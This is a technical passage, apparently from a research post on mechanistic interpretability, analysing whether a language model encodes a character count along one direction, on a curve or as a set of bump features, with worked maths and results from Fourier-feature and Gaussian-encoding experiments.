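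The number of latents also depends on the SAE's settings. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs on synthetic mixtures of curves and surfaces and varied how many latents could be active per input. At an intermediate setting, a small group of latents spanned each shape's subspace and jointly represented points across the whole shape. With more latents active, many redundant ones responded at each point. A later layer can compute the same linear functions in all these cases, because h is the same.

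Apollo Research raise a more general version of this worry in *activation space interpretability may be doomed*. They argue that decomposing a layer's activations in isolation is likely to find features that describe the activations' statistics, rather than the features the network uses in its computation. A comment on the post gives the example of an MLP that only rotates a plane. The MLP needs no information about a curve lying in that plane, yet a dictionary trained on the MLP's input and output would still split the curve into separate latents.

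### Yes-or-no questions

Many readers only have to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the line has passed 50 characters. They can do this by comparing w·h with a threshold, which amounts to asking on which side of a hyperplane h lies. (A hyperplane is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and so on.)

In six dimensions, a hyperplane can realise every yes-or-no labelling of at most seven points. Its six weights and constant can be chosen to give any seven outputs at seven points in general position. Any eight points can be divided into two groups whose convex hulls overlap, and no hyperplane can separate those groups because a point in the overlap would have to lie on both sides. On the circle, the limit is three points. With the four compass points, no line can separate north and south from east and west, because the segment joining the first pair crosses the segment joining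 the second.

Ten anchor points are therefore too many, but only just. For N points in general position in d dimensions, the number of labellings a hyperplane can realise is

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For ten points in six dimensions this gives 932 of the 1,024 possible labellings. If the points lie along a curve that no hyperplane crosses more than six times, the 92 missing labellings are exactly those that switch between yes and no seven, eight or nine times from one end to the other. Thresholds switch once and bands twice, so both are safe.

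The rank limit is much less restrictive for these questions than for a lookup table with ten unrelated values, which needs ten free numbers. But the count of labellings ignores margins. A hyperplane may separate the average vectors correctly but pass so close to some of them that noise puts individual tokens on the wrong side. Also, for all 150 counts, the formula gives only about 29 billion of the roughly 10⁴⁵ possible labellings.

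### Bumps from a threshold on a curve

A reader with a nonlinearity can make its own bumps. Let the count determine an angle θ on a circle of radius r. An MLP neuron whose weight vector has length 1 and points towards the angle θ₀, with a threshold of t, computes

ReLU(r cos(θ − θ₀) − t)

For t between 0 and r, this is a bump centred on θ₀. It is positive only where the cosine exceeds t/r, so its half-width is arccos(t/r), which is 25.8° when t/r = 0.9 and 60° when t/r = 0.5. If the 150 counts were spread evenly around the circle, these bumps would extend about 11 and 25 counts to each side. The narrower one is about as wide as the Haiku latent that is active from 35 to 55 characters.

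An SAE encoder performs this calculation, and an MLP neuron could perform it on the same vector. Narrower bumps have lower peaks. The peak height is r − t, which is 0.5r for the wider bump and 0.1r for the narrower one.

A layer of such neurons is not bound by the rank limit. Take ten of them with r = 1, t = 0.9 and preferred angles 36° apart. Only one neuron is active at each preferred angle, so the layer's outgoing weights can assign any ten values to the ten angles, even though the input has two dimensions. Each neuron peaks at only 0.1, so its outgoing weight must be ten times the desired value, which amplifies the noise passing through the neuron by the same factor. The network's bump basis here consists of neurons in the reading layer, while the residual stream holds only the circle.

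The number of bumps a single neuron can make depends on how often the curve crosses the hyperplane where the neuron switches on. A straight line crosses a hyperplane at most once, so the neuron's on-off pattern is a single step. A circle crosses at most twice, which allows one bump. Curves that bend through more dimensions can cross more often. Consider the closed curve

(cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, cos 3θ, sin 3θ)

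Any weighted sum of these coordinates is a wave with no component faster than three cycles per turn. Such a wave can cross a threshold up to six times, so one neuron can respond to three separate ranges of θ.

The extra dimensions also make it easier to build a narrow bump. With a weight of 1 on each of the three cosines, the sum is cos θ + cos 2θ + cos 3θ, which peaks at 3 when θ = 0. A threshold at half the peak leaves a bump with a half-width of about 28.5°. On the plain circle, the threshold had to be at 90% of the peak to get a bump this narrow. The sum falls below zero beyond 45° and rises slightly above zero again near 127°, but the threshold removes these ripples.

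### Bumps from a single direction

A layer can build bumps even if the count lies along a single direction, using the three-ReLU method that tested whether two numbers are equal. The triangular bump centred at 52.5 is

φ(c) = [ReLU(c − 37.5) − 2 ReLU(c − 52.5) + ReLU(c − 67.5)] / 15

At a count of 60, the three terms are 22.5, −15 and 0, which gives the correct value of one half. Beyond 67.5, the slopes cancel and the output stays at zero.

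Neighbouring bumps can share neurons, so all ten bumps need only ten neurons, with thresholds at the ten centres, plus a constant. With a constant of 3, outgoing weights of −2, 5, −6, 7, 0, −11, 11, −5, −1 and 2, each divided by 15, reproduce the lookup table of the digits of pi. Each weight is the change in slope needed at that neuron's threshold.

In this network, the residual stream represents the count along one direction, and every neuron's response is a ramp. No component has a bump-shaped tuning curve, but the output exactly matches a weighted sum of ten bumps. Lookup-table behaviour is therefore not evidence that a network's activations contain bumps.

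With ramps, the output at high counts depends on large terms cancelling, which makes it sensitive to small errors in the weights. At a count of 150, the neuron with threshold 82.5 has an activation of 67.5, so a 1% error in its weight of −11/15 shifts the output by 0.5. With the triangular bumps, a 1% error in a single weight shifts the output by at most 0.09, and only at counts near that weight's bump.

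### When a dot product measures distance

Neurons and attention heads compute dot products, whereas an RBF unit needs a distance. The two are related by

‖h − v‖² = ‖h‖² + ‖v‖² − 2 h·v

If ‖h‖ is constant, the distance from h to a fixed vector v depends only on h·v and shrinks as h·v grows. *A Connection between GRBF and MLP* (Maruyama, Girosi and Poggio, 1992) uses this relation to show that, for inputs of fixed length, every MLP neuron is a radial function whose weights act as its centre.

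The function does not always look like the usual bump, however. Maruyama and colleagues studied neurons with a sigmoid, a smooth step from 0 to 1, and found that the response matches a Gaussian well when the bias is below minus the length of the weight vector. The output of such a neuron stays below 0.5. In their experiments, trained networks did not always satisfy this condition. When the bias is higher, the response is still radial but has a broad plateau around its centre.

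Transformers normalise the activation vector before each layer, usually by rescaling it to a fixed length. The count occupies only a few of the vector's dimensions, so when the vector's other contents grow, the rescaling shrinks the part that represents the count. The radius r therefore changes from token to token. Normalisation scales the signal and the interference from other features by the same factor, as Vompa (2026) notes in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, but it doesn't scale a neuron's threshold.

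Narrow bumps are very sensitive to changes in r. With t = 0.9, the half-width is 35° at r = 1.1, 25.8° at r = 1, and 19° at r = 0.95, and the neuron is never active at r = 0.9. With t = 0.5, the half-width stays between 56° and 63° as r varies from 0.9 to 1.1. The higher-dimensional curve also reduces this sensitivity, because it allows narrow bumps with a lower threshold.

### Attention as a comparison of distances

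An attention head can measure how close two numbers are when they belong to different tokens. It computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each token it might attend to, and it scores each pair by their dot product. Let the current token hold the number a and another token the number b. If the key is (b, b²) and the query is (2a, −1), the score is

2ab − b² = a² − (a − b)²

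The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total. The factor exp(a²) is the same for every key and cancels, so the attention is proportional to exp(−(a − b)²), a Gaussian bump in a − b. For a = 3 and five tokens with b = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the attention weights are 0.01, 0.21, 0.56, 0.21 and 0.01. Multiplying every score by a constant changes the width of the bump. Replacing 2a with 2(a + m) moves the peak to tokens where b exceeds a by m.

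The squared term is essential because if both tokens supplied only a position along a single direction, the score would be the product ab, and for positive a the largest b would always get the highest score. Gurnee and colleagues give this as a reason for a multidimensional code, because comparing a count with a line width along single directions multiplies them, and the product has no natural threshold. An earlier part of the network has to compute b², which puts the keys on a parabola, itself a curve code in two dimensions.

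Numbers can also be represented as angles on a circle of radius r. The dot product of two points is then r² times the cosine of the angle between them, and a rotation, which is a linear operation, can add an offset to the angle. Haiku's heads for detecting the end of a line align their curves in much the same way.

The circle has an advantage when some token carries no number and has a constant score instead. The parabola's a² term then no longer cancels, so the attention depends on a as well as on the difference, while the circle's score has no such term. Adding −a² to the parabola's query and a constant 1 to its key removes the term but requires another dimension.

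These are special cases of a general relation. *Online Vector Quantized Attention* (2026) shows that softmax attention is the same as Gaussian kernel regression when queries and keys have length 1. Each token acts as an RBF unit centred on its key, the vector the head would copy from that token acts as the unit's weight, and the softmax makes the activations sum to 1. For this equivalence, the keys only need to be equal in length, since the query's length contributes the same factor to every token.

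When key vectors differ in length, long keys can attract attention regardless of their distance from the query. *Gaussian Kernelized Self-Attention for Long Sequence Data* (2021) describes a speech-recognition model that avoids this by scoring each pair of tokens with a Gaussian of their difference. This amounts to removing the length terms from attention with shared query and key weights. Some vision models build in a similar comparison for position. In *Transformed CNNs* (2021), each positional attention head has a centre, which is the offset it attends to most strongly, and a locality strength that sets how tightly attention concentrates there.

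### Linear encoding and linear access

So far the activation vector has mostly contained a single variable. A real residual stream contains many at once, and probably more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. Garg and colleagues separate two claims that researchers often treat as one:

- Linear representation: the activation vector is a sum of feature values times fixed directions, as in an SAE's reconstruction.
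- Linear accessibility: for each feature there is a weight vector whose dot product with the activation vector gives the feature's value to within a small error ε.

Suppose there are m features, of which at most k are active at a time. Classical results on compressed sensing show that a nonlinear algorithm can recover all the values from about k log(m/k) dimensions. Garg and colleagues prove that linear recovery needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions, and that on the order of k² log m is enough.

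A reader for one feature picks up interference from each of the k other active features, in proportion to the overlap between its weights and their directions. In the worst case, all k overlaps have the same sign and add up, so each must be smaller than ε/k to keep the total below ε. Random directions in d dimensions have overlaps of about 1/√d, so d must grow with k².

Vompa considers typical inputs instead. Overlaps of random sign partly cancel, so their sum grows only as √k, and a number of dimensions proportional to k log m is enough for linear recovery with high probability. For a million concepts with 100 active, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that the worst case requires about 920 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and 20,000 for linear recovery. A typical transformer has 4,096. These estimates set the unknown constants in the formulas to 1, so they only indicate the scale. Vompa's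 formula has explicit constants. For the same million concepts without added noise, about 15,000 dimensions are enough to keep the error below one half in 99% of cases. Fewer may be enough, but the figure shows that slower growth with k does not necessarily make the requirement small.

Bumps are unusual features for these theorems because neighbouring bumps are active together and have similar directions. In Anthropic's 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Olah notes that nearby points on a feature manifold are nearly parallel by definition. He considers adding "almost linearly readable" to the definition of a linear representation, since this property might not follow from the other criteria for multidimensional features.

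*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) uses a similar idea as a test, counting a feature as in linear superposition if a linear decoder can recover it with an R² close to 1. Bumps on a circle fail this test because a linear readout of a circle is always a cosine plus a constant. For evenly spread angles, the best linear readout has an R² of 0.61 for the bump with a half-width of 60° and 0.26 for the one with a half-width of 25.8°. A linear decoder can recover the sine and cosine of the angle exactly.

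A ReLU latent is active exactly when a weighted sum of h exceeds a threshold, so a single hyperplane always separates the activation vectors where the latent is active from those where it is not. Garg and colleagues prove that adding a bias and an increasing activation function to a linear probe does not substantially raise the number of on-off features that a layer can make accessible. A single neuron is therefore as limited on yes-or-no questions as a linear readout with a threshold. The lookup tables above were possible because they used a whole layer of neurons followed by another weighted sum.

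Vompa places ReLU SAEs in the linear regime for this reason, and cites a proof that transformers can implement iterative nonlinear decoding across their layers. A language model could therefore pack features more densely than a ReLU SAE can separate them, and its later layers could read values of a variable that no SAE latent represents.

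## When one direction, a curve or a full set of bumps is enough

The choice among the three codes depends mostly on what later layers compute from the count and how noisy the activations are. Uncertainty about the count also matters, because it is the only case where a nonlinear layer cannot compensate for a code with too few dimensions.

### Cut-offs, matches and tables

If the count c is represented along a single direction, every weighted sum has the form α + βc. This suits any effect that grows steadily with the count. If the output layer adds such a sum to the score of the newline token, each additional character multiplies the newline's odds against every other token by the same factor, e^β. The probability of a newline climbs smoothly from near 0 to near 1, giving a soft cut-off. An MLP neuron with a threshold can produce a sharper cut-off.

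Adding 5 to the count is also easy, since it only means moving the activation vector 5 steps along the direction. But an attention head can't use a single direction to find a match, because its score multiplies the count by the line width k. Even if the query and key also carry constants, the score for a given k is linear in the count, so it can't peak at a count of k − 5.

On a curve, the score can peak there if a single matrix moves the point for every count to the point for that count plus 5. Curves built from waves have such a matrix. If the coordinates come in pairs cos nθ and sin nθ, with θ proportional to the count, rotating each pair by n times a fixed angle moves every point along the curve by the same number of counts. Gurnee and colleagues note that a generic curve with a lot of bending has no such matrix, but the count curve in Haiku does.

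An arbitrary table assigns an unrelated output to each count. The outputs of several such tables can be arranged in a grid with one row per count and one column per linear readout. According to *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025), a paper on scores between search queries and documents, the smallest number of dimensions that can produce such a grid is its rank. A single readout therefore needs only one dimension, however irregular its table, because the network can store the table's output directly. With 150 counts, 150 unrelated readouts need 150 dimensions, or 149 if each readout can add its own constant.

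Yes-or-no tables take fewer dimensions if each readout has to pick out only a few counts. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, also study search, but their theorems apply here with counts as the documents and readouts as the queries. If every readout selects k of n counts, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for all possible selections. One way to see this is to store the powers c, c², …, c²ᵏ along with a constant. A readout for the counts a₁, …, a_k can then compute

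½ − (c − a₁)²(c − a₂)² … (c − a_k)²

which is a weighted sum of those powers. It equals ½ at the chosen counts and is at most −½ at every other whole number.

But the powers are enormous compared with this gap. Bangachev and colleagues measure the margin, which is the distance between the scores and the threshold when all vectors have length 1. For k = 5 counts out of n = 150, the margin they guarantee in 11 dimensions is about 10⁻²⁵, too small for any noisy network to use. With unlimited dimensions, the best margin is roughly 1/(2√k), or about 0.2 here. Reaching a margin of that order takes an unknown constant times k log(n/k) dimensions, where k log(n/k) is about 17 here.

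### Linear readers, nonlinear readers and shared bumps

A linear readout can compute a function only if that function is already a linear combination of the activations. An MLP layer can instead build the function from a single direction by adding ramps together, as in the lookup table of pi's digits.

Neuroscientists make a similar distinction between two kinds of neural code. *Inference and Computation with Population Codes* (Pouget, Dayan and Zemel, 2003) compares four cells that tell a cricket the direction of an air current with the many evenly spaced, bump-shaped cells typical of mammalian cortex. The cricket's cells prefer directions 90 degrees apart, and weighted sums of their activities can produce only mixtures of four broad tuning curves. The cortical code can compute a nonlinear function g through its connections alone. If the bumps are very narrow, the input cell for each value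 s connects only to the output cell for g(s). Wider bumps need graded weights, but the principle is the same.

How much does it cost to build such a basis from scratch? A table for 150 counts has 150 free numbers. A constant supplies one of them. Each dimension of the count's code supplies at most one more, and so does each neuron whose incoming weights stay fixed from table to table. To be able to produce every table, a layer therefore needs

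dimensions + neurons ≥ 149

A single direction reaches this limit with 148 neurons, whose ramps start at counts 2 to 149.

If three layers each need many unrelated tables and build their own ramps, they use 444 neurons in total. An early layer could instead build the basis once with 148 neurons and write it into the residual stream, where the later layers would read it with weighted sums. This uses 296 fewer neurons but occupies 149 dimensions of the residual stream in every layer along the way. If the later layers use only, say, 20 functions of the count, the full basis is wasteful, because the early layer could write those 20 answers instead. A full shared basis is worthwhile when several layers use many unrelated functions. Smooth functions are more closely related, so layers can read many of them approximately from a curve in a few dimensions.

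The number of SAE latents is not enough to tell whether a network represents a variable with one direction, a curve or a full set of bumps, because an SAE can spread even a simple shape over many latents. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), SAEs used dozens of latents to represent a circle in two dimensions.

### Noise and range

Gurnee and colleagues also give resolution as a reason for extra dimensions. To decide whether the next word fits, the model has to tell neighbouring counts apart across a wide range. If the counts lie on a straight line, either the two ends are very far apart or neighbouring counts are very close together.

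Suppose the activations carry noise with standard deviation σ in every direction, and neighbouring counts must be 4σ apart, so that a choice between two neighbours is wrong 2.3% of the time. On a line, 150 counts then span 596σ. Even if the line is centred on the origin, each end is 298σ from it.

Normalisation makes this worse. Rescaling every vector to the same length projects the line onto a sphere, where even an infinitely long line covers at most 180 degrees, or 1.2 degrees per count. Evenly spaced counts get less than this near the ends of the line, where the projection squeezes neighbours together. The smallest gap between neighbours can be at most 0.39 degrees, and when it is that large, the whole range covers about 90 degrees.

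On a circle, neighbouring counts are 2.4 degrees apart, so keeping them 4σ apart takes a radius of 95σ. The earlier six-dimensional curve has waves of one, two and three cycles per turn. The faster waves increase the angle between neighbours to 5.2 degrees without lengthening the vectors, so a length of 44σ is enough. If every count had its own direction, neighbours would be 90 degrees apart and a length of 2.8σ would be enough.

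That last option uses up dimensions, and it also makes a miscount of one character as large an error as a miscount of 100, because both produce vectors at right angles to the correct one. On a curve, a miscount of one would produce almost the correct vector. Gurnee and colleagues make this point in a footnote. The best code therefore keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable but similar.

Haiku does not reliably separate neighbouring counts, at least early on, since probes that read the count after layer 1 have a root-mean-square error of 5 characters. The resolution argument therefore explains why a curve beats a line of similar length, but is less convincing as a claim about how much precision the model needs. The argument fits well for a second variable in the same model, the number of characters remaining on a line. This number matters only below about 40, and two dimensions hold 92%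 of the variance in its average vectors.

In Anthropic's 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Olah suspected that models bend curves more than their basic shape requires to keep nearby values distinct. If so, it is risky to keep only the first few principal components, where a curve looks clean, and dismiss the rest as noise, because the rest may give neighbouring values the right distances from each other.

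### Rippling and ringing

Gurnee and colleagues propose a compromise: a rippled curve that winds back and forth through a few dimensions as the count increases. They illustrate it with 150 unit vectors arranged in a ring, each similar to its near neighbours and at right angles to the rest, and keep only the five dimensions that best preserve these similarities. The resulting curve ripples, and the similarities between its points show the same ringing as Haiku's decoder directions.

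Fourier analysis explains the ringing. The similarity depends only on the angle Δ between two positions on the ring, so it is a sum of waves in Δ. A narrow peak needs slow and fast waves in nearly equal amounts, which cancel each other away from the peak. Five dimensions have room only for a constant and the two slowest waves. For a very narrow peak, what remains after rescaling is

similarity = (1 + 2 cos Δ + 2 cos 2Δ) / 5

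With 150 counts around the ring, this falls from 1 to 0 at a distance of 30 counts and to −0.25 at 44 counts. It then rises back to 0 at 60 counts and reaches 0.2 on the opposite side.

A curve in five dimensions can avoid ringing, but its peak must then be wider. Giving the slow waves more weight can produce the similarity ((1 + cos Δ)/2)², which falls steadily to zero and reaches half height at 66 degrees instead of 44. Neighbouring counts are then only 2.4 degrees apart, no farther than on a plain circle, compared with 3.4 degrees on the rippled curve.

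Gurnee and colleagues got the same pattern from a physical simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on each side and repelled all the others. Reducing the range of attraction made the curve ripple more.

Ripples can also arise without any pressure to keep values apart. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) study word embeddings, which are vectors learned only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. They prove that if this frequency depends only on the time between the two years in a pair, the years' embeddings vary as waves along each principal component, with faster waves having smaller amplitudes. The slow waves form the overall loop and the fast ones form the ripples. Embeddings trained on Wikipedia matched the predictions closely,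 and so did activations in language models.

The effect doesn't require the words for the values to occur together. When Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months from the statistics, the months still formed a circle in the right order. They attribute this to the many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", that are tied to a season.

A rippled curve for years or months does not by itself show that a network needs the resolution. The explanation applies less directly to the character count, because the count is not a word in the text and Haiku has to add it up from token lengths. Whatever their origin, the fast waves help linear readouts. On a closed loop, the best linear readout of position explains 61% of the variance using only the slowest pair of waves and 83% using the slowest three pairs.

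### A belief split between 20 and 80

Suppose the network cannot tell which of two earlier tokens began the line, and gives equal probability to counts of 20 and 80. One natural way to store this belief is to average the vectors for the possible counts in proportion to their probabilities, much as an attention head averages information from different tokens. A linear readout that returns f(c) for a known count then returns

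p(1)f(1) + p(2)f(2) + … + p(150)f(150)

which is the average of f under the belief. If f is 1 above 50 and 0 otherwise, the result is one half, the probability that the count exceeds 50.

A single direction cannot store a belief split evenly between 20 and 80. The average of the vectors for 20 and 80 is exactly the vector for 50, so a nonlinear layer that receives it cannot distinguish the split belief from certainty about 50. However many bumps the layer builds from this vector, they would all be centred on 50 instead of on 20 and 80.

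On a circle, the average of the two vectors points towards 50 but has only 31% of the usual length. Gurnee and colleagues interpret length as the model's confidence in its estimate. But a broad, bell-shaped belief centred on 50, with a standard deviation of about 37 counts, gives the same vector. The six-dimensional curve separates the two beliefs. If each pair of waves has a strength of 1 when the model is certain the count is 50, the second and third pairs have a strength of −0.81 for the split belief and nearly zero for the broad one.

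There are always other beliefs that a small number of dimensions cannot separate. A belief over N values is a list of N probabilities adding up to 1, so it has N − 1 degrees of freedom. If the code has fewer than N − 1 dimensions, some change to the probabilities leaves the averaged vector the same. Adding a little of that change to a uniform belief gives a different belief with an identical vector. Distinguishing all beliefs over 150 counts therefore takes 149 dimensions, the same number that linear readouts need for every table. (By a theorem in topology, no other continuous encoding can do it with fewer.)

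Zemel, Dayan and Pouget (1998), in *Probabilistic Interpretation of Population Codes*, developed this idea for neurons. They argue that if a rat is unsure which of two places it is in, the place cells for both should be active. In their model, each cell's mean activity is the average of its tuning curve over the belief, which is the formula above with a bump as f. They had no data on how place cells respond then, so they simulated 50 cells and a belief with two equal peaks.

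A standard decoder, which assumes one true value, reduced the wide version of this belief to a single sharp spike. A decoder designed to find a whole distribution recovered both peaks, whether wide or narrow. A third decoder, which added up a fixed bump for each cell in proportion to its activity, recovered wide peaks but blurred those narrower than the bumps.

Pouget and colleagues explain that a population of N cells can also store N coefficients of a distribution with sine waves, rather than bumps, as tuning curves. They consider bumps usually better for learning and computation when the probability is concentrated on a few values. The need to represent uncertainty is therefore a reason to use many dimensions, but only a weak reason to use bumps. A bell-shaped belief doesn't need many dimensions, because two numbers, its centre and its width, describe it.

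In an averaged code, uncertainty about one value is also hard to distinguish from the presence of several values. Two half-active groups of bumps could mean one count that is either 20 or 80, or two weakly present counts. Zemel and colleagues suggest using the total activity to indicate how many objects there are, which requires a fixed standard for the activity of one object. Gurnee and colleagues left open how Haiku represents uncertainty about its character count.

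### Three tasks under three codes

The table compares the codes on three tasks, for known counts and widths from 1 to 150. The full set of bumps has one narrow bump per count. Because the bumps add up to 1, they need only 149 dimensions if readouts can add a constant. The neurons are ReLU units between the residual stream and the output.

| Task | Single direction | Curve | Full set of bumps |
|---|---|---|---|
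| Is the count more than 80? | 1 dimension, no neurons | 2 dimensions, no neurons | 149 dimensions, no neurons |
| Is the count within 5 of the limit? | 2 dimensions, 2 neurons | 4 dimensions, 1 attention head | 298 dimensions, 1 attention head |
| Any 150-entry table | 1 dimension, 148 neurons | 6 dimensions, 143 neurons | 149 dimensions, no neurons |

A weighted sum and one threshold are enough to answer the first question from any of the three codes, so the extra dimensions add only resistance to noise.

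The second task involves two variables, the count c and the limit k. If each is represented along a single direction, an attention head first has to copy the limit to the current token. Two neurons then compute ReLU(c − k) and ReLU(k − c), which sum to |c − k|, and the output compares this distance with 5.5. If the count can never exceed the limit, the output can compare k − c with 5.5 directly, without any neurons.

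With a curve, the attention head can compare the count with the limit itself. If the counts from 1 to 150 lie 2 degrees apart on a circle, with a gap so that 1 and 150 are not neighbours, the score is highest when the count equals the limit. Another token with a fixed score can act as the threshold. But the score barely changes when the distance between count and limit goes from 5 to 6, so the head's weights have to multiply it by about 660 for attention to drop from 90% to 10% over that one character. On the six-dimensional curve, a factor of about 150 is enough. With bumps, a factor of 4.4 is enough, because the head can give a score of 1 to every pair of values within 5 of each other and 0 to all other pairs.

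For the third task, each dimension removed from the code requires one more neuron in the layer that reads it. Some individual tables need far fewer neurons than this, but parity does not. Its value changes 149 times, which requires 149 straight pieces, and making these from a single direction takes 148 neurons.

These numbers also don't account for noise. A neuron that responds to just one of 150 counts on a circle peaks at 0.09% of the radius, so its outgoing weight must be over a thousand times the desired output, which amplifies any noise. The numbers also apply only when the count is known. If 20 and 80 are equally likely, the 148 neurons reading a single direction return the table's entry for 50, while a weighted sum of the bumps returns the average of the entries for 20 and 80.

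## Experiments that give small networks different encodings of a number

A layer of 148 ReLU neurons can turn a single direction into any table of 150 entries, but training still has to find suitable weights. To test whether a basis makes them easier to find, one can keep the task and the network the same and change only the encoding of the input number. Most experiments of this kind come from computer graphics, where a small network learns the colour at each position in an image.

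### Spectral bias and Fourier features

A network that receives a position as a raw coordinate learns the slowly varying parts of a function first and the rapidly varying parts much later, if at all. This tendency is known as spectral bias. Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, explain it with a theory that treats a very wide network, trained in very small steps, as a linear system. The training error then splits into components that shrink independently. After t steps, component i has shrunk by a factor of about

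e^(−ηλᵢt)

where η is the step size and λᵢ depends on the network and the input encoding. For raw coordinates, λᵢ falls steeply as the frequency of the component rises. If it is a thousand times smaller for one component than for another, that component takes a thousand times as many steps to learn.

Their remedy is to replace the coordinate with sines and cosines of several frequencies, called Fourier features. This puts the position on a curve built from waves, like the six-dimensional curve described earlier. If wave j has frequency bⱼ and amplitude aⱼ, the dot product of the codes for two positions a distance Δ apart is

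a₁² cos(2πb₁Δ) + a₂² cos(2πb₂Δ) + … + aₘ² cos(2πbₘΔ)

which depends only on the distance. According to the theory, the trained network's output is then a weighted sum of copies of one function of distance, with a copy centred on each training point. That is the form of an RBF network, although none of the neurons need have a bump-shaped tuning curve. The function describes how far each training example influences the output.

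In one experiment, Tancik and colleagues trained networks on 32 points from a one-dimensional signal and varied the amplitudes of the fast waves in the encoding. Stronger fast waves always lowered the training error, but the error on new points was lowest at an intermediate strength and rose beyond it as the networks began to overfit. With only the slowest wave, which puts the position on a plain circle, the networks essentially never learned the signal's high-frequency components.

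For images, they trained a four-layer network on a quarter of the pixels and tested it on the rest. The scores below are peak signal-to-noise ratios in decibels, where an increase of 10 decibels means one tenth of the mean squared error.

| Encoding of the pixel's coordinates | Natural images | Images of text |
|---|---|---|
| Raw coordinates | 19.32 | 18.40 |
| One circle per coordinate | 21.71 | 20.48 |
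| Waves with geometrically spaced frequencies | 24.95 | 27.57 |
| Waves with random frequencies | 25.57 | 30.47 |

The gap between the first and last rows corresponds to a drop in squared error to about a quarter for natural images and a sixteenth for text, which has sharper edges. The spread of the random frequencies mattered much more than the shape of their distribution. Deeper networks needed fewer waves. Training the frequencies along with the other weights did not help, because the frequencies hardly changed.

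Recent work finds similar advantages on other tasks. *Persistence Positional Encoding* (2026) classifies graphs using pairs of numbers that record when a topological feature appears and disappears. In the same network, random Fourier features averaged 72.20% accuracy over eight datasets, compared with 64.92% for raw coordinates, though raw coordinates did slightly better on one dataset. With a transformer, Fourier features also beat a learned two-layer encoder by 5.49 points, although such an encoder can in principle learn its own basis. *Universal Hypernetworks for Arbitrary Models* (2026) trains a network to generate another network's weights from their indices. Training was more stable with random Fourier features than with raw indices or regularly spaced waves.

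*Understanding NTK Variance in Implicit Neural Representations* (2025) proves that, with enough random waves of high enough frequency, the codes for different positions are less similar on average than the raw coordinates, which is one reason for the benefit.

### Rows of Gaussian bumps

In *Rethinking positional encoding*, Zheng, Ramasinghe and Lucey (2021) tested whether bumps can encode a position as well as waves do. They encoded a position x between 0 and 1 as the activations of a row of evenly spaced Gaussian bumps of width σ, and gave this code to a single linear layer. They argue that two properties of an encoding determine how well it works.

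The first is its stable rank. If the codes for all positions form the rows of a matrix, the stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It is roughly the number of directions in which the codes vary substantially. For N positions and a long enough row of bumps, it is

min(N, 1 / (2√π σ))

On a line of 150 characters, the stable rank is about 2.8 for bumps with a width of 15 characters and about 42 for bumps with a width of 1 character. The ordinary rank can be much higher, but using the weaker directions requires large weights, which make wide bumps sensitive to noise.

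The second property is whether nearby positions have similar codes. For Gaussian bumps, the similarity between two positions a distance Δ apart is exp(−Δ²/4σ²). Two counts 5 characters apart have a similarity of 0.97 with the wider bumps and 0.002 with the narrower ones. A high stable rank helps a linear layer memorise its training points, and similarity between neighbours helps it interpolate between them. Narrowing the bumps raises the stable rank but makes neighbours less similar.

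Zheng and colleagues tested different encodings of position on ten rows of pixels from a photograph. With a separate unit for each position, the layer fitted the training pixels well but did poorly on the pixels in between. A code built from shifted copies of a single sine wave, which has a rank of only 2, did poorly on both sets of pixels. With Gaussian bumps, the test score was roughly constant for widths between about 0.13 and 1.3 times the spacing of the training points, and was lower for widths outside that range.

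The bumps also gave more consistent results than random Fourier features when the code had few dimensions, because the quality of a small random set of frequencies depends on luck. *Learning Positional Embeddings for Coordinate-MLPs* (2021) learned the shapes of the bumps. The learned bumps beat random Fourier features when the network trained on 25% or 10% of the data.

Zheng and colleagues also trained four-layer ReLU networks and measured the stable rank at each layer. Networks given raw coordinates built a higher-rank code themselves, raising the stable rank from one hidden layer to the next before computing the output, but this made training considerably slower. Networks given Gaussian bumps or random Fourier features started with a high enough stable rank and converged faster.

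### The encoding matters most to a linear reader

A follow-up paper, *Trading Positional Complexity vs. Deepness in Coordinate Networks* (Zheng, Ramasinghe and colleagues, 2022), varied the depth of the network as well as the encoding. The researchers fitted rows and columns of images with networks that had zero, one or two hidden layers. With no hidden layer, Gaussian bumps with a width of 0.003 worked well, but results got worse as the width grew to 0.01 and then 0.07. One hidden layer made up for this, and a second added little. On a line of 150 characters, the three widths would be 0.45, 1.5 and 10.5 characters.

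The experiments on whole images compared two ways of combining the codes for the horizontal and vertical coordinates. The first places the two codes side by side. A linear layer can compute only additive functions from this combined code, as with the count and the line width, so a four-layer network took it as input instead. The second multiplies every bump for one coordinate by every bump for the other, and a single linear layer took the resulting 65,536 products as input.

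| Encoding | Side by side, four-layer network | All products, linear layer |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced frequencies | 26.12 | 19.73 |
| Geometrically spaced frequencies | 26.11 | 23.55 |
| Random frequencies | 26.58 | 24.34 |
| Triangular bumps | 25.96 | 26.65 |
| Gaussian bumps | 26.17 | 26.69 |

The four-layer network's scores all lie within 0.7 decibels of each other, so it made little difference whether the network received bumps or waves. The linear layer's scores range over 7 decibels, with both kinds of bumps ahead of all three sets of waves, because the wave codes had too low a rank. With Gaussian bumps, the linear layer took 2 seconds to train, compared with 23 for the four-layer network, partly because the pixels lay on a regular grid, which allows a shortcut in the calculation. When the training pixels were at random positions, the four-layer network scored slightly higher,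 at 24.63 decibels to the linear layer's 23.97.

This comparison is the clearest experimental support for the distinction between linear and nonlinear readers.

### Numerical columns in tables

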